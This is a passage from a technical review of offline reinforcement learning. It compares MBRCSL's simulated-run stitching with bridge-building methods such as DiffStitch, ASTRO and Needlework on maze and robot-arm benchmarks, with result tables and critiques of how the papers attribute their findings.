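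However, the published filter would discard these runs. It keeps a simulated run only if its return exceeds the best return anywhere in the logs. That best return is 1, earned by agents that started at $s_1$, and no run can exceed it. Comparing each run with the best logged run from the same starting state would fix this, though with continuous states the program would need a rule for which starting states count as the same.

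### A maze with one join

The main test is a maze in which a ball must roll from a start S to a goal G, with a reward that increases as the ball gets closer to G. Half of the logged runs take a long detour to G. The other half start along the short route but stop at a point M, for a very low return. The best plan is to go to M and then on to G, which no logged run does. The best logged return is 71.8.

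The table gives average returns over four training runs for policies trained on the original logs and on the simulated runs that MBRCSL kept.

| Policy | Original logs | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Return-conditioned feedforward network | | 91.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.2 | 79.8 |
| Cloning (best 10% of the logs, or all simulated runs) | 54.0 | 83.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 34.8 | 49.0 |

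The full MBRCSL method scored 91.5, well above the best logged return, so the policy must have found a better route than the detour. Its score is still below 137.9, the best return in a separate dataset that includes the complete short route. But ordinary RCSL policies trained on that dataset averaged between 90 and 113, so the simulated routes were about as useful for training as real ones.

The Decision Transformer's low score on the original logs is weaker evidence than it seems, because its target was only the best logged return. The result from training the same kind of network on simulated runs is more informative, because the score rose from well below the best logged return to above it.

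Plain cloning of the simulated runs also beat every logged run. The simulation and the filter had therefore stitched the trajectories before any policy used a return as input. Conditioning on the return added 8.5 points over cloning, but the standard deviation between training runs was about 7 for both methods. A return-conditioned network that outputs a distribution over actions instead of a single action averaged 62.7, below cloning.

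Although CQL uses dynamic programming, it scored below both the Decision Transformer and filtered cloning on the original logs. CQL with networks up to eight times as wide scored between 44 and 52. *Free from Bellman Completeness* again attributes these results to a lack of Bellman completeness without measuring it. MOPO, which combines a dynamics model with learned values, averaged 77.9, but with a standard deviation of 41.9.

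### Three tasks for a robot arm

The same paper tests MBRCSL on a simulated robot arm that has to complete two phases, such as opening a drawer and then grasping an object inside it. Some logged runs perform only the first phase, while others begin with that phase already complete and perform only the second. The reward is 1 for finishing the second phase and 0 otherwise.

The table gives success rates in percent. The first column is not in the paper. It is the product of the logged agents' success rates in the two phases, which is the rate to expect from a policy that is as reliable as they were and has no trouble with the join.

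| Task | Logged rates multiplied | Cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | MBRCSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object, place it in a tray | 36 | 7 | 0 | 22 | 48 |
| Open a drawer, grasp the object inside | 42 | 38 | 0 | 11 | 51 |
| Close a blocking drawer and open the one below, grasp the object | 54 | 61 | 0 | 34 | 68 |

On the blocking-drawer task, plain cloning succeeded 61% of the time without using returns, a value function or simulated runs, so joining the two phases can't have been hard. After the first phase, the logged agents usually performed the second, and the cloned policy did the same. Copying common behaviour was enough, as on stitch-easy. MBRCSL's 7-point lead on the drawer task is small compared with its standard deviation of 9 points. Most of the evidence for the method comes from the pick-and-place task, where MBRCSL succeeded 48% of the time and cloning 7%.

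*Free from Bellman Completeness* attributes the Decision Transformer's scores of zero to a lack of expert trajectories, but the cloned policy scored higher without any. Conditioning on a return may have caused the failures. Every logged run that performs the first phase has a return of 0, so a target of 1 occurs only in runs where that phase is already complete. A network given this target at the start may reach for an object in a drawer that is still closed. Its context of 20 past steps could also have kept it imitating the runs that perform the first phase.

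(The rule of exceeding the best logged return can't have applied literally here, because successful logged runs already earn the maximum of 1. The experimenters presumably kept the simulated runs that succeeded.)

### The number of simulations

The copy does not try to choose well. It imitates the logged agents, and the method waits for a run in which all the choices happen to be right. Suppose a good route has $k$ junctions and the copy takes the right branch at each with probability $p$, independently. By a simple calculation that is not in the paper, the average number of simulations for each useful run is

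$$\frac{1}{p^k} = p^{-k}$$

If the copy takes the right branch half the time, a single good run needs an average of 2 simulations with one junction and 1,024 with ten. If it takes the right branch only a tenth of the time, ten junctions need ten billion. Performance on the pick-and-place task levelled off at about 3,000 kept runs, so collecting that many would take about 3,000 times as many simulations.

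The same exponential growth limits return coverage in ordinary logs. Simulation helps because computer time is usually cheaper than real experience, and because it can produce combinations that the logged agents never would, however long they ran. But good combinations remain rare. The computation tabular Q-learning needs grows much more slowly.

The experiments required only one join each, so they did not test this drawback. In the maze, the share of simulated runs that passed the filter was highest when the two kinds of logged run were about equally common, and it fell when either kind was rare. The final policy's score did not clearly depend on this balance, because simulation continued until the same number of runs had passed the filter in each case.

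### Wrong models and lucky outcomes

The filter keeps the runs with the highest predicted returns, so it also selects the model errors that most inflate those returns. Suppose 1 simulated run in 1,000 finds a real short route, and 10 in 1,000 reach the goal because the model wrongly predicts that the ball can pass through a wall. Of the 11 runs that the filter keeps, 10 are impossible. Simulating more runs does not change this proportion. Small errors also accumulate, so a model that is right 99% of the time at each step is right throughout an 80-step episode only 45% of the time.

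On the pick-and-place task, MBRCSL's success depended on both its dynamics model and its model of the logged agents' behaviour. Replacing the transformer dynamics model with a set of plain feedforward networks lowered the success rate from 48% to 0, and so did replacing the diffusion model that imitates the logged agents with a simpler one. When some agents go left and the others go right, a network that predicts a single typical action may go straight ahead, which none of them did. A diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, can represent several distinct choices.

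Even a perfect model would not help if outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each between a safe option with a reward of 0.5 and a bet that gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If the best logged run won one bet and played safe once, its return is 1.5. Only simulated runs that stitch together two winning bets exceed this, so the policy trains entirely on runs that bet twice. Yet two bets return only 0.2 on average, while two safe choices return 1. *Free from Bellman Completeness* names stochastic environments as an open problem for the method.

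### Building a bridge between two logged trajectories

Other methods choose where to join two trajectories and generate the segment between them, so they don't rely on a simulated agent happening to take every correct action. They also add new actions, whereas goal swapping only relabels logged steps.

*Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn and Montana, 2022) replaces single steps of a logged trajectory with jumps to better states in other trajectories. *DiffStitch* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) connects the end of a poor trajectory to the start of a good one. *ASTRO* builds connecting segments to states that it estimates to be a set number of steps away. *Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) adds short connecting segments to real-robot recordings of camera images and arm positions.

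| Method | Length of a bridge | Check that the bridge is possible | Policies trained on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepburn and Montana | One step | The new next state must look more likely than the logged one | Cloning, and two methods that build on cloning |
| Li and colleagues | Up to about 100 steps | A dynamics model predicts every step again, and large errors rule the bridge out | IQL, TD3+BC, Decision Transformer |
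| *ASTRO* | A set number of steps | A dynamics model simulates the actions and measures how far they end from the target | IQL and flow Q-learning |
| Ren and colleagues | A few steps | A separate network predicts whether the actions reach the target | Imitation with a diffusion policy |

### Which joins are worth making

Hepburn and Montana's program goes through a trajectory and, at each state $s$, searches the logs for a better next state $\hat{s}'$ than the logged one $s'$. It has several dynamics models $\hat{p}_i$ and a value function $V$, and it accepts a jump only if

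$$\min_i \hat{p}_i(\hat{s}' \mid s) > \max_i \hat{p}_i(s' \mid s) \quad \text{and} \quad V(\hat{s}') > V(s')$$

The new state must have a higher value than the state that actually came next, and the lowest estimate of its likelihood must exceed the highest estimate for that state. Another network supplies the action. The rebuilt trajectory replaces the old one if its predicted return is higher by some margin. The program then retrains the value function and repeats the process, for five rounds in all.

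This method does use dynamic programming. It trains $V$ with the same kind of update as the Q-learning examples, except that it averages over the logged behaviour instead of taking a maximum, and each round improves on the behaviour of the round before. This lets it avoid MBRCSL's blind search, but also makes it depend on the accuracy of the values. The longer paper, *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications* (2022), notes that the method evaluates $V$ only in logged states, where overestimation is less of a danger.

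*ASTRO* also uses dynamic programming, but to train an encoder so that the distance between two encoded states approximates the smallest number of steps between them. Two points on either side of a wall are then far apart, which removes the main weakness of joining states by their coordinates. However, the distance is the same in both directions, so it can't represent steps that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as a robot falling over.

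For the robot recordings, Ren and colleagues use only the length of successful demonstrations to decide which bridges to add. If one demonstration has 100 steps left and another has 60 left from a similar situation, a 10-step bridge from the first to the second would save 30 steps, so it is worth adding. A bridge can also lead from a failed demonstration to a successful one. This method requires no value function, but it assumes that only success matters and that every successful demonstration can be repeated from where the bridge ends.

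Li and colleagues choose the two trajectories at random, one from a poor group and one from a good group. A diffusion model then generates a way the poor trajectory might continue, and the program finds the generated state most similar to the start of the good one. That state's position in the continuation sets the length of the bridge. Their similarity measure compares only the directions of two state vectors, so in a maze described by two coordinates, the points (1, 1) and (5, 5) would count as identical. They tested the method on walking robots and a robot hand, where this matters less.

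### Can the agent cross the bridge?

Each check relies on a network trained on the logs, and it may be wrong about a bridge, which by definition joins states that the logs don't connect. Hepburn and Montana reduce this risk by adding a single step at a time and landing only in logged states. But their likelihood describes where logged agents tended to go, which can differ from where an agent could go. They also model it as a single bell-shaped distribution, which is highest in the middle even if the logged agents always went to one side or the other.

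*ASTRO* compares its check with Li and colleagues' design, in which one model generates the states and another fills in the actions. In the large ant maze, 17.4% of that design's results violated the dynamics, compared with 5.3% for the full *ASTRO* method. On *OGBench*'s stitch data for that maze, adding *ASTRO*'s bridges raised IQL's success rate from 26.2% to 51.7%, while *DiffStitch* raised it to 35.0%. In the giant maze, IQL stayed at 0 with either method. Choosing the targets at random raised flow Q-learning's average over four tasks from 18.6 to 24.6, compared with 36.8 for the full method.

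These gains show that value-based methods also benefit from explicit bridges between trajectories, presumably because real trajectories rarely meet. *ASTRO* trained no return-conditioned policy, so its gains are only indirect evidence about RCSL.

Ren and colleagues measure most directly whether bridges work. They train a verifier on short recorded segments, which show which actions led to which observation. For negative examples, they keep the actions but replace the target with one that is too far away or from another recording. When they replay accepted bridges in a simulator for three tasks, only about 61%, 76% and 78% end within 5 centimetres of the target.

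The check was essential even on the task with the highest landing rate, where replacing the verified bridges with the same number of unverified ones reduced the policy's success rate from 53.2% to 20.4%. A bridge may miss slightly, so the training examples stop where it ends, and the policy learns the continuation from the original recording. On a real robot, the method beat the strongest alternative by 24 percentage points at folding sweaters and by 18 at loading a dish rack. In simulation with near-optimal demonstrations, the gain was between 0 and 4 points.

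### A Decision Transformer trained on the bridges

Of the four bridge-building methods, only *DiffStitch* reports results for a return-conditioned policy. In principle, its bridges should help with both of the Decision Transformer's problems. When a bridge joins a poor trajectory to a good one, the poor trajectory's returns-to-go rise, and the network trains on an example of good behaviour following a poor history.

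The bridges modestly raised the Decision Transformer's average score over nine locomotion datasets, from 73.1 to 76.1. Much of this gain came from Hopper medium-replay, where the score rose from 83.6 to 96.1. When Li and colleagues kept only a fifth of the samples in that dataset, the bridges raised the score from 49.3 to 75.1, so they seem to help most when good runs are scarce. The score fell slightly on two of the other Hopper datasets. These tasks do not require stitching, and the experiments included no maze, so the gain could come from more varied training data.

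The generated data also could not replace the logs. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the Decision Transformer scored 90.8 with the original data, about 92 with a mixture and 1.2 with the generated data alone. The scores of IQL and TD3+BC collapsed in the same way. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise, which is a little surprising because each new trajectory is supposed to contain long stretches of two real ones. MBRCSL trained its final policy only on simulated runs and did well, though in much simpler environments and after discarding every run that did not beat the logs.
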